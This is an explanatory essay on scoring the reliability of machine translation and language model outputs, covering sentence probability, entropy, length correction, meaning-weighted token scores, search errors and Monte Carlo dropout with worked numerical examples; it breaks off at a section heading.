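# Sentence Probability and Dropout Agreement as Signals of Whether Generated Text Is Reliable

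## What reliability means here and how a score is tested

A neural language model writes one piece of text at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece given the text so far. Machine translation systems and chatbots both work this way. A translation may read fluently but mean something other than the original, and an answer may be plausible but false. Checking the output requires a human translation or a known answer, and the person using the system normally has neither. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that take little extra computation and tend to be lower when the output is bad. Two candidates are the probability the model assigned to its own words and the agreement between its outputs when someone runs it again with small random changes.

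What counts as reliable depends on the task. Translation quality comes in degrees, and people often rate it from 0 to 100, a method called Direct Assessment. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, gave professional translators a scale on which a score up to 10 meant the translation was incorrect, 30 to 50 meant it had major mistakes, and 70 to 90 meant it closely preserved the meaning. An answer to a factual question is usually either right or wrong. In translation studies, "hallucination" means output detached from the source text, while in question answering it means an invented or unsupported claim.

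### How a model writes

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model is translating the German sentence "Die Katze schläft" and has so far produced "The cat". The network computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In this example, where all figures are invented, "is" gets 0.5, "sleeps" gets 0.4 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.1. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. After "is", the next distribution might give 0.7 to "sleeping" and 0.3 to "asleep". The program stops when it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole output is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the source and the tokens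 before it.

The rule for picking tokens is a separate choice from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. After "The cat", it picks "is" (0.5) and then "sleeping" (0.7). If the end marker has probability 0.95, this continuation has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.33. Beam search extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. It would produce "The cat sleeps", whose continuation has probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Greedy decoding does not produce it because "sleeps" is less probable than "is" as the first token. Token sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs differ. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.25 when asked "What is the capital of Australia?", it will return Sydney in about a quarter of its runs.

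Dropout adds randomness inside the network. During training, the program sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, which makes the network less prone to overfit its training data. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input several times, with different units missing each time. In an example from Fomicheva and colleagues, their system mistranslated an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika into English about a silver thread and a candle. With dropout on, the thread became a bullet in one run, the candle became a penny or a carpenter in others, and one run produced a chicken and a coffin. A good translation of a different sentence hardly changed between runs, and the largest change was "gap" in place of "split".

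### Quality estimation

Quality estimation is the task of predicting how good an output is without a correct reference to compare it with. According to *QuEst* (Specia, Shah and colleagues, 2013), this work predates neural translation. It began in the early 2000s under the name "confidence estimation" and was modeled on the confidence scores used in speech recognition. A six-week workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 2003 led to *Confidence estimation for machine translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004), which used Chinese-to-English data and tried to tell correct output from incorrect, for both whole sentences and single words. Blatz and colleagues had to propose several definitions of "correct" because none was obvious. Specia and colleagues judge the workshop's many trials unsuccessful and give two reasons. The trials aimed to predict automatic metrics such as BLEU, which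 counts overlaps with a reference translation and is hard to interpret for one sentence, and the translations of the time were so poor that the few good ones were hard to find.

Interest returned when the translation industry took up machine translation and wanted to know which sentences needed an editor. By then the usual approach was supervised. Researchers collected translations, had people rate them, and trained a separate program to predict the ratings. *QuEst*, a toolkit for this, used features such as sentence length, the ratio of source to target length, and the probability of the sentence under a language model. Specia and colleagues separated black-box features, which need only the texts and outside resources, from glass-box features, which come from inside the translation system. On the three datasets where they could compare the two, glass-box features alone predicted worse than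 black-box features, but a pruned combination of both beat black-box features alone. This gave some support, in the older statistical systems, to the idea that a system's internals hold extra information about its mistakes, though as a supplement to black-box features.

Neural networks later replaced the hand-made features. One of the supervised systems that Fomicheva and colleagues used for comparison first trains a network to predict words in translated text, then trains a second network on human ratings. This requires a lot of parallel text, plus rated translations from the right domain, and few languages have both. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) notes that most quality estimation is still trained and evaluated on modern language pairs with established benchmark data, which Pali-to-English lacks.

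Fomicheva and colleagues proposed an unsupervised approach that uses only the translation system, without the labels. They assume that the more probability the system concentrates on its output, the better the translation. They use human ratings only afterwards, to test this assumption.

Who can compute a score depends on how much access to the model it needs. Recent papers mostly use "white-box" for full access. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) adds a "gray-box" level, where users can see token probabilities but not the model's internals. A score built on token probabilities needs gray-box access. Monte Carlo dropout needs white-box access because it involves switching off units inside the network. Comparing the texts of several sampled answers needs only black-box access, which is a large practical advantage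 with commercial models that return only text.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A spread-out distribution can have two causes. In the cat example, "sleeps" and "is sleeping" split the probability because both are good translations. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task itself and would remain even with more training data. The Australia example has one right answer, and the quarter of the probability on "Sydney" reflects something the model has not learned. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Only epistemic uncertainty is a warning of error, but both kinds lower the probability of the chosen words. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the likelihood of a language model's sequence cannot by itself distinguish the two.

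Several runs with altered networks can, at least in theory, separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The standard method uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is 0 bits if one option has all the probability and 1 bit if two options split it evenly. The method averages the distributions from all the runs and takes the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty. It then calculates the entropy of each run separately and averages those values to get the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part. If one run gives Canberra all the probability and another gives it all to Sydney, the total is 1 bit and the aleatoric part is 0, so the epistemic part is 1 bit. If both runs split the probability evenly between "sleeps" and "is", the total and the aleatoric part are both 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0.

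However, this calculation can misclassify uncertainty when the runs agree. If a network gave 0.7 to Canberra and 0.25 to Sydney every time, whichever units were missing, its uncertainty would come out as purely aleatoric, although the question has a single answer. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the class of model and the features it uses. The distinction still helps explain why a score fails. Kang and colleagues observe that testing a score against correct and incorrect answers in effect tests it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A score that drops whenever a sentence has many good translations will do badly on such a test, even if it measures total uncertainty well.

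### Calibration and ranking

We might want a score to be calibrated or to rank outputs well. If a score is calibrated, then 80% of the outputs that score 0.8, for example, are right. To rank well, it only has to give bad outputs lower scores than good ones, whatever the numbers are.

Good calibration does not imply good ranking of correct answers above wrong ones, or vice versa. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but the score is useless for finding the mistakes. Dividing calibrated scores by ten ruins their calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged.

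Even classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, are not always well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of its day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but no longer well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration is harder to assess for free text, because many different answers can be valid, which leaves no single target whose probability can be compared with a success rate.

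Most studies of sentence probability and dropout agreement test only how well a score ranks answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that a score may order answers well even if its values are on the wrong scale. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that ranking is less interpretable and less useful in deployment. Both positions seem right, but for different users. An editor with time to check 100 sentences needs only the order, whereas a hospital deciding whether to act on one answer needs to know how often answers with that score are wrong. A good ranking gives the hospital this only after scores are mapped to success rates on labelled data.

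### The metrics, worked on five outputs

Suppose a system translates five sentences, and each translation has a score and a human quality rating. The score here is the average log-probability per token, and values closer to zero mean the translation is more probable. The numbers are invented.

| Output | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 90 |
| B | −0.3 | 40 |
| C | −0.4 | 80 |
| D | −0.6 | 70 |
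| E | −0.9 | 20 |

The score puts E last, correctly, but it places B, a poor translation, above C and D.

**Pearson correlation** (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It multiplies each output's deviation from the average score by its deviation from the average quality, adds up the products, and scales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. Zero means no linear relation. Here r is 0.68, but it falls to 0.09 if E is removed. A correlation therefore depends on how many very bad outputs the test set contains, as well as on the score.

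**AUROC** is the chance that a random bad output has a lower score than a random good one, so each output must first be labelled good or bad. If a translation is bad when its quality is below 50, B and E are bad, and there are six pairs of one bad and one good output. E scores below A, C and D, and B scores below A only, so four of the six pairs are in the correct order and AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value under 0.5 means that bad outputs tend to score higher than good ones. AUROC also depends on the quality cutoff. If "bad" means below 75, D joins the bad outputs and AUROC rises to 0.83, even though the scores are the same.

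**Precision at 90% recall** is the share of flagged outputs that are bad when outputs are flagged from the lowest score upwards until at least 90% of the bad ones are caught. Catching both B and E requires flagging E, D, C and B, so precision is 2/4, or 0.5. When bad outputs are rare, precision can be low even if few good outputs are flagged. If 100 of 10,000 translations are bad, flagging 90 of them along with 5% of the good ones gives a precision of about 15%.

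**The prediction rejection ratio (PRR)** can be computed without sorting outputs into good and bad. An evaluator discards the outputs one at a time, lowest score first, and records the average quality of those that remain. The evaluator then repeats this in the best possible order, worst quality first. Discarding at random leaves the average at 60.

| Outputs discarded | Average quality kept, by score | Best possible order | Random order |
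|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 65 | 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

The second column is the rejection curve. It dips at the third step because ranking by the score removes C but keeps B. PRR is the area between this curve and the random one, divided by the area between the best curve and the random one. The gains over the random value of 60 add up to 55 for the score and 85 for the best order, so PRR is 55/85, or 0.65.

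Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, prefer PRR because a correlation shows little about how much quality a user would gain, and because AUROC depends on a cutoff that different papers have chosen rather arbitrarily. PRR still needs some measure of quality, and any faults in that measure affect PRR too. Kang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but PRR is negative for a score that discards good outputs first, and both teams report negative values for some methods.

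The similarity between the three results of 0.68, 0.67 and 0.65 is a coincidence. Random guessing gives a score of 0 on Pearson correlation and PRR but 0.5 on AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.67 is about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking.

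## Scores computed from token probabilities

A score based on token probabilities has to combine them into one number, whether the output has five tokens or five hundred. Every simple way of combining them ranks some good outputs below bad ones.

### The basic scores

Suppose an output has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives the usual scores for an output of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, using natural logarithms.

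| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | 0.324 |
| Sentence probability | (log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T | −0.28 |
| Perplexity | exp(−sentence probability) | 1.33 |
| Spread of log-probabilities | standard deviation of log p₁ … log p_T | 0.24 |

Raw sequence probability is the chance that token sampling would produce exactly the given output. Papers on large language models often call it maximum sequence probability (MSP) because they compute it for the most probable output they can find. Some, including *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), take its negative logarithm, so that a higher number means more uncertainty.

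Sentence probability is the score used in the earlier example of five translations. Fomicheva and colleagues call it TP, and other papers call it Seq-Logprob. Perplexity is a rescaling of sentence probability, so the two always produce the same ranking. A perplexity of 1.33 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.33 equally likely tokens at each step.

These scores use only the probabilities of the tokens in the output, whereas mean softmax entropy uses the whole distribution at each step. It averages the entropy over the vocabulary, −Σ p log p, across the positions in the output. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. The entropy at that step is 1 bit if one other token has the remaining 0.5, but 3.8 bits if fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, even though sentence probability is the same in both cases.

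Entropy has the opposite weakness because it does not depend on which token the program picked, as Dinh and Niehues (2025) point out in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.25, the entropy at that step is the same after either answer, but the log-probability is −0.36 for Canberra and −1.39 for Sydney.

### Long outputs

Raw sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls as an output gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token output scores 0.35 and a forty-token output scores 0.015, which makes the longer output look much less trustworthy even though its tokens are just as probable. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a key problem with raw sequence probability. Averaging the token log-probabilities solves it, since both outputs then score −0.11.

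Bakman and colleagues note that averaging produces a length-corrected score that is no longer a true probability. For example, if a model has four equally likely outputs of two tokens each, their raw probabilities are 0.25 and add up to 1, but their length-corrected scores are 0.5 and add up to 2. This hardly matters for ranking, but it does matter for methods that treat the scores as a distribution.

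Padding is a more practical worry, because it can raise the average log-probability without making the answer more reliable. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, for a score of −0.69. If it instead writes "The answer is Paris", with 0.99 for each of the first three words and 0.5 for the last, the score rises to −0.18, even though the probability of "Paris" is the same. Whether to average therefore depends on why outputs differ in length. A long translation usually has a long source sentence, so penalising its length would be unfair, but a long answer to a short question may just contain more predictable words.

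### One wrong word among many probable ones

An output with nineteen tokens at probability 0.95 and one at 0.05 has a sentence probability of −0.20. An output with twenty tokens at 0.8 ranks lower, at −0.22, even though the improbable token in the first output may be a wrong name or number. The raw product also ranks the second output lower, at 0.012 against 0.019.

Fomicheva and colleagues found a real pair of this kind among their Estonian-English translations. Professional translators rated one translation 62 out of 100 and the other 1. The translations' sentence probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the worse one scored slightly higher. Its function words were very probable and its content words improbable, which made its average close to that of the better translation.

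They therefore tried the spread of the token log-probabilities, which they call Sent-Std. They motivate it with the token probabilities [0.1, 0.9] and [0.5, 0.5], which have the same mean but may come from very different behaviour. However, sentence probability averages logarithms, so it already separates this pair, with mean log-probabilities of −1.20 and −0.69. The pair [0.4, 0.9] and [0.6, 0.6] better shows what spread adds, because both have a mean log-probability of −0.51 but their spreads are 0.41 and 0. Spread does not measure the overall level of the probabilities, so an output whose tokens are all improbable can have a spread of zero.

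A cruder remedy is to score the output by its least probable token, as one of the baselines in *CoT-UQ* (2025) does. This ranks the output with the 0.05 token last, as it should. However, many improbable tokens are harmless. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that in language models' written reasoning, words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" were often improbable merely because other openings would have worked equally well. Words that express doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", were also common among the improbable tokens. As a compromise, the paper used the least probable 10% of tokens. Including more than about 15% weakened the signal because the additional tokens were mostly probable.

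#### Weighting tokens by meaning

Another approach gives more weight to the words that carry the answer. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, use the example of the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" and the answer "density of an object", in which only "density" matters. In the answers they analysed from a 13-billion-parameter model, most tokens contributed little meaning, but together these tokens accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

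Their method, TokenSAR, removes each token in turn and uses a separate model to measure how much the meaning changes. It divides these changes by their total to get weights that add up to 1, then takes the weighted sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. The following example uses invented probabilities and weights.

| Token | Weight | Probability, answer A | Probability, answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
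| density | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| of | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| an | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| object | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Sentence probability is −0.48 for both A and B. With the weights applied and the sign kept so that higher is better, A scores −0.18 and B scores −1.16, so B is clearly the more doubtful answer.

MARS, the method of Bakman and colleagues, keeps the weights closer to equal. Each token's weight is the mean of its share of the meaning and 1/T, the weight it would have in a plain average. The same example then gives −0.33 and −0.82. To find the shares, they mask part of the answer and use a model trained to grade answers to check whether the rest still matches the original. Masking single tokens works badly for names like "William Shakespeare", where each half depends on the other, so they mask whole phrases and divide a phrase's weight among its tokens. They then trained a small network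 of 110 million parameters to produce the phrases and weights in one pass.

Both methods depend on another model's estimate of what matters. MARS turns the raw importance values into shares with a very sharp softmax, so a difference of 0.05 between two phrases becomes a ratio of about 150 to 1. If the grading model rates the wrong phrase highest, that phrase gets almost all of the meaning-based weight.

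### Several correct wordings

Suppose a model can word a correct answer in three ways and gives each wording a probability of 0.3. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.9, but whichever wording the model writes scores only 0.3. If the model answers another question incorrectly, and a single wording of that answer has a probability of 0.5, the wrong answer ranks higher. Giving important words more weight does not help if those are the words that vary between wordings.

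Dinh and Niehues show this with Whisper, a speech model that can translate audio. In one Vietnamese sentence it correctly produced "elephants" with high probability. In another it produced "raccoons" where the speaker had said "giraffes", and no token had a high probability. Probability matched correctness in both cases, but not at a third point, where the model divided most of the probability among a comma, "like" and "such as", all of which would have been fine. The tokens Whisper chose mostly had probabilities close to 1 when it only transcribed speech, where there is one correct text, but their probabilities were much more spread out when it translated.

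Token probabilities can also mislead on factual questions. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a LLaMA-2 model asked to name a president gave its top choice, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377. Many other presidents would also have been right. When asked about the future of the universe, the model gave one hypothesis a high probability, although physicists have not settled the question.

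#### Crediting all the dominant tokens

Dinh and Niehues correct the score by adding up the probabilities of all the leading tokens. They sort the tokens from most to least probable and look for large drops in probability. A drop counts if it exceeds both a fixed share of the higher probability, 30% or 40%, and a small absolute threshold. Every token above the last such drop is "dominant". If the chosen token is dominant, its score is the total probability of all the dominant tokens. Otherwise, its score is its own probability. Suppose the comma has probability 0.35, "like" 0.30, "such" 0.25 and the next token 0.02. The only large drop comes after "such", so each of the first three tokens would get a score of 0.90. The output's score is the average of its token scores.

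This reportedly raised the average correlation with quality by 0.208 over raw sequence probability. Some of that gain may come from averaging, since the raw probability had no correction for length.

The rule assumes that all the leading tokens are acceptable, which is often false for factual questions. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.25, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens, the last large drop comes after Sydney. The rule then counts both cities as dominant and gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a score of 0.95. The method treats any split among leading tokens as aleatoric uncertainty, but the uncertainty in this case is epistemic.

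*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the same problem by training an output layer that scores each token separately, so that several can score close to 1. Training requires examples of wrong tokens. Drawing these by frequency alone did not fix the underconfidence, because some of the tokens drawn were valid alternatives. Excluding dominant tokens from the draw worked better.

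#### Comparing only rival claims

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) use meaning to decide which alternative tokens to count. They distinguish uncertainty about what to mention next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself, only the last of which suggests an error.

Suppose a biography reads "She studied film", and the model's alternatives at the last word were as follows (the numbers are invented):

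- "film", 0.30
- "cinema", 0.15, which means the same
- "law", 0.15, a rival claim
- "abroad", 0.40, a different kind of information

A language-inference model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares each alternative sentence with the original. Claim-conditioned probability divides the total probability of the alternatives that mean the same as the original by the total for those that either mean the same or contradict the original. In this example it is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, whereas the raw probability of "film" was 0.30. The method multiplies these values over the words of a claim and gives function words a value of 1.

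In one example, a model wrote a biography of Madonna with the wrong number of awards. Claim-conditioned probability flagged the number of awards, while multiplying the raw probabilities flagged a correct claim. Claim-conditioned probability would also treat Canberra and Sydney as competing answers, which adding up dominant tokens does not. Its weakness is that it relies on an inference model to classify unfinished sentences. For example, someone can study both film and law, so the score depends on the inference model labelling the two a contradiction even though they are compatible.

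#### Going back to the numbers before softmax

Ma and colleagues argue that softmax discards the information needed to tell whether a model has many good options or lacks knowledge. The network's outputs before softmax, called logits, could be 20 and 18 for two tokens, or 30 and 28, and both pairs would give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Ma and colleagues interpret larger logits as more evidence from training. They compute one uncertainty from how evenly this evidence is spread across the top tokens and another from its total. Under this interpretation, the model has several suitable answers when several tokens have high logits, and lacks the knowledge when all logits are low.

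It is not clear why logits should have this meaning. The standard training loss is the same for logits of 20 and 18 as for logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss as one term that resembles a loss for evidence and another that limits the size of the logits, but the rewritten loss still has the same value. Training may still produce informative logits in practice, so support for this interpretation has to come from experiments.

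### Outputs chosen for their probability

Greedy decoding and beam search look for probable outputs. If we then judge those outputs by their probability, we are using the same criterion we selected them by.

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on English-French translation. Only 20% of the tokens chosen by beam search had a probability below 0.7. Human translations scored much lower, although professional translators judged them about as good, preferring the system's version 46% of the time and the human one 42%. Scores from outputs produced in different ways are therefore not comparable, and scores from beam search fall in a narrower range.

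A very thorough search can also find bad outputs that have high probability. In that study, between 1% and 2% of the training examples had a copy of the source sentence instead of a translation. The trained model gave a low probability to the first copied word, but after three copied words it was almost certain to copy the rest. A long untranslated sentence can therefore have a high average token probability. Copies made up 2.6% of outputs with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

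Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search that always finds the most probable translation. For 51.8% of the sentences in an English-German test set, the most probable translation was empty. A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, which favors short outputs, and an empty translation contains only the end marker. Exact search lowered the BLEU score from 30.3 to 2.1. Ordinary beam search gave good translations largely because it failed to find the most probable output.

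This is strong evidence against ranking translations by raw sequence probability, but weaker evidence against sentence probability. Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison on about half of the test set, where exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without length correction and 36.4 with it, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They conclude that length correction does not fix the underlying problem. They may be right, but it recovered 9.2 of the 9.8 BLEU points that exact search lost relative to beam search.

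Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the fault lies more in the search for a single best output than in the model. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence by token sampling. The empty translation appeared about once among a sentence's samples, if at all, and the samples' lengths and word choices were close to those of human translations. But the model spread probability over so many translations that even the most probable one had very little. For over a third of the German-to-English sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. For Nepali and Sinhala, in text unlike the training data, the samples covered less than 1% of the total probability and included the beam-search output for fewer than one sentence in ten.

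These studies used translation systems from 2018 to 2020, and the problem depends on the task. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) found that grammar correction systems did not make frequent search errors, and their most probable outputs were not too short. A sentence usually has few good corrections, so the probability is split among fewer outputs.

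### The case for the single most probable output

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, defend raw sequence probability, at least for the most probable output. Earlier work had used sequence probability as a convenient baseline without a theoretical justification.

Their argument starts from proper scoring rules. These rules penalise a forecast according to what happens, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. Each rule leads to a measure of uncertainty, which is the penalty a model should expect if its own distribution generates the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the output that occurs. The expected penalty is then the entropy over all possible outputs, which researchers can only estimate by sampling many of them.

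The zero-one rule assigns a penalty of 0 if the most probable output occurs and 1 if any other output does. The expected penalty is therefore 1 minus the probability of the most probable output. If that probability is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.3. The calculation uses only this one output's probability, so no sampling is necessary.

Finding the most probable output exactly is still infeasible for long texts, so G-NLL uses the output of greedy decoding as an approximation. The score is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of that output's tokens. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, as in the sleeping cat example. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and outputs of four tokens, it was usually close, while estimates of the entropy varied a lot even with many samples.

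Aichberger and colleagues reject length correction because the derivation calls for the probability of the output, not a per-token average. The padded answer about Paris supports them. Padding raised the answer's length-corrected score from −0.69 to −0.18, although its raw probability barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49.

The score follows mathematically from the zero-one rule, but whether it is suitable depends on whether that rule suits the task. The rule counts every wording but one as a failure. Eikema and Aziz similarly observe that searching for the most probable translation would be the best strategy if only an exact match had any value, which is a poor standard for translation. For a one-word answer, an exact match is close to what we want. In the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, G-NLL did especially well on short phrases. They acknowledge that it ignores meaning, and they describe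 a version that adds up the probabilities of all outputs with the same meaning, but that version again requires several outputs.

The derivation of G-NLL also drops the epistemic term from the full expected penalty. This term accounts for not knowing which network is the right one, and computing it would mean comparing many networks. Without it, a model that is confidently wrong still gets a good score.

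### Access to log-probabilities

Users of a commercial interface that returns token probabilities need to know whether temperature has been applied to them. Sampling usually involves a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable token even more probable. If Canberra has probability 0.7, Sydney 0.25 and one other city 0.05, a temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra to 0.88.

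*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a popular program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities computed at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. The user would see a probability of 0.7 for Canberra, although the program picks it 88% of the time. This is convenient for estimating reliability because the scores stay comparable when someone changes the sampling temperature, but the product of the returned probabilities is not the chance of drawing that output.

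Interfaces also limit how many alternative tokens they show. OpenAI's maximum was 20 per token when Moslonka and colleagues wrote. Sentence probability requires only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, but entropy requires those of the alternatives too. In 180,000 tokens from one Mistral model, the probability outside the top ten was typically less than 0.0001, so a short list is nearly enough to calculate entropy.

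If an interface returns only text, one can feed that text to an open model and record the probabilities it assigns. Dinh and Niehues did this with translations from other systems. The score reflects the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

The common kind of diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, in no fixed order, so there is no left-to-right chain of probabilities to multiply. Suppose two blanks should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the network fills both in the same pass, it gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Multiplying these gives "New York" and "New Angeles" 0.25 each, although the true values are 0.5 and 0. Researchers can estimate a lower bound on the probability of a finished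 text by repeatedly blanking out parts of it and having the network predict them, but this takes many extra passes and doesn't give the exact probability that an ordinary language model provides as it writes.

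## Scores computed by running the model with dropout

Every score so far comes from a single network with fixed weights. A network with different weights might fit the training data equally well and still give the same output a very different probability. If we had many such networks, we could put more trust in the outputs they agreed on. Training many translation systems takes a lot of compute, so Monte Carlo dropout instead makes the variants by removing different units from one trained system.

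### Dropout as a way of drawing networks

Bayesian statistics gives a formal version of this idea. It starts with a prior distribution over the weights w and uses the training data to turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The probability of an output y for an input x is then an average over all possible networks:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

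A network may have millions of weights, so nobody can compute this posterior exactly. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution q(w), adjusting the parameters of q to bring q as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that ordinary dropout training already fits the distribution q over networks. Their q starts from a matrix of weights M for each layer. Each unit that feeds into the layer is kept with some fixed probability, and otherwise its column of M is set to zero. A complete set of these random choices is a mask, and each mask gives one network. Fitting q means choosing M to minimise the KL divergence, which comes down to the average error on the training data over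 random masks plus a penalty on large weights. Dropout training with weight decay, a standard form of that penalty, minimises the same two terms. On this account, drawing a new mask for a network trained this way is drawing a network from q, and averaging predictions over masks approximates the integral.

Strictly, the posterior in this derivation is that of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. The derivation also assumes dropout before every weight layer.

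Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and used them to predict values far beyond it. The network confidently predicted an implausible value when dropout was off. With dropout on, the average prediction was still implausible, but the runs differed widely, which was a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

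### The procedure

For a translation system, the steps are as follows.

1. Train the system with dropout and note the rate, which is the share of units removed.
2. Translate the sentence as usual, with dropout off. This is the output that the user reads.
3. Switch dropout on at the training rate and run the same sentence N times, with a new random mask each time.
4. In each run, either feed the existing translation through the network and record the probabilities of its tokens, which is rescoring, or have the network decode a new translation.
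5. Summarise the N results in one number.

Fomicheva and colleagues trained their systems with a dropout rate of 0.3, kept that rate for scoring, and used 30 runs. Using more than 10 runs barely improved results on their development data. Other fields use much the same method. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on telling real astronomical detections from false ones, also uses the training rate. It averages the predicted probability over N dropout masks and takes the variance as the epistemic uncertainty.

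### Rescoring one fixed output

Let s₁ to s_N be the sentence probabilities of one fixed translation in the N runs. Fomicheva and colleagues define three scores from them:

- **D-TP**, the dropout-averaged probability, is the mean of s₁ to s_N.
- **D-Var** is their variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean.
- **D-Combo** is 1 − D-TP / D-Var.

The table works these out for three invented translations with three runs each.

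| Translation | Sentence probability in each run | D-TP | D-Var | D-Combo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, probable and stable | −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.007 | 46 |
| B, improbable and stable | −1.1, −1.2, −1.3 | −1.2 | 0.007 | 181 |
| C, improbable and unstable | −0.6, −1.2, −1.8 | −1.2 | 0.24 | 6 |

D-TP correctly ranks A first. D-Var is the same for A and B, even though B is improbable in every run. Fomicheva and colleagues found that D-Var did much worse than D-TP in their tests, and they attribute this to variance alone not measuring how probable the output is.

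D-Combo should make up for this by using both quantities, but the printed formula raises the score both when the mean log-probability falls, which is a bad sign, and when the variance falls, which is a good sign. D-TP is negative because it is a mean of log-probabilities, so D-Combo equals 1 + |D-TP| / D-Var. Translation A is the best of the three, but its D-Combo score ranks second whether we read high values as good or as bad.

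The conflict would disappear if the mean were an ordinary probability, which is positive. D-Combo would then fall whenever the mean rose or the variance shrank, so low values would consistently be good, which is how Fomicheva and colleagues interpret them. They took these measures from *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation* (2019), which computes the mean and variance of translation probabilities, so the printed formula may mix two conventions. The 2019 paper also used the measures for a different purpose, to give less weight to bad machine-made sentence pairs in training data. Variance was among the best measures for that purpose, but success there is poor evidence that a score can estimate quality.

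#### Averaging logs or averaging probabilities

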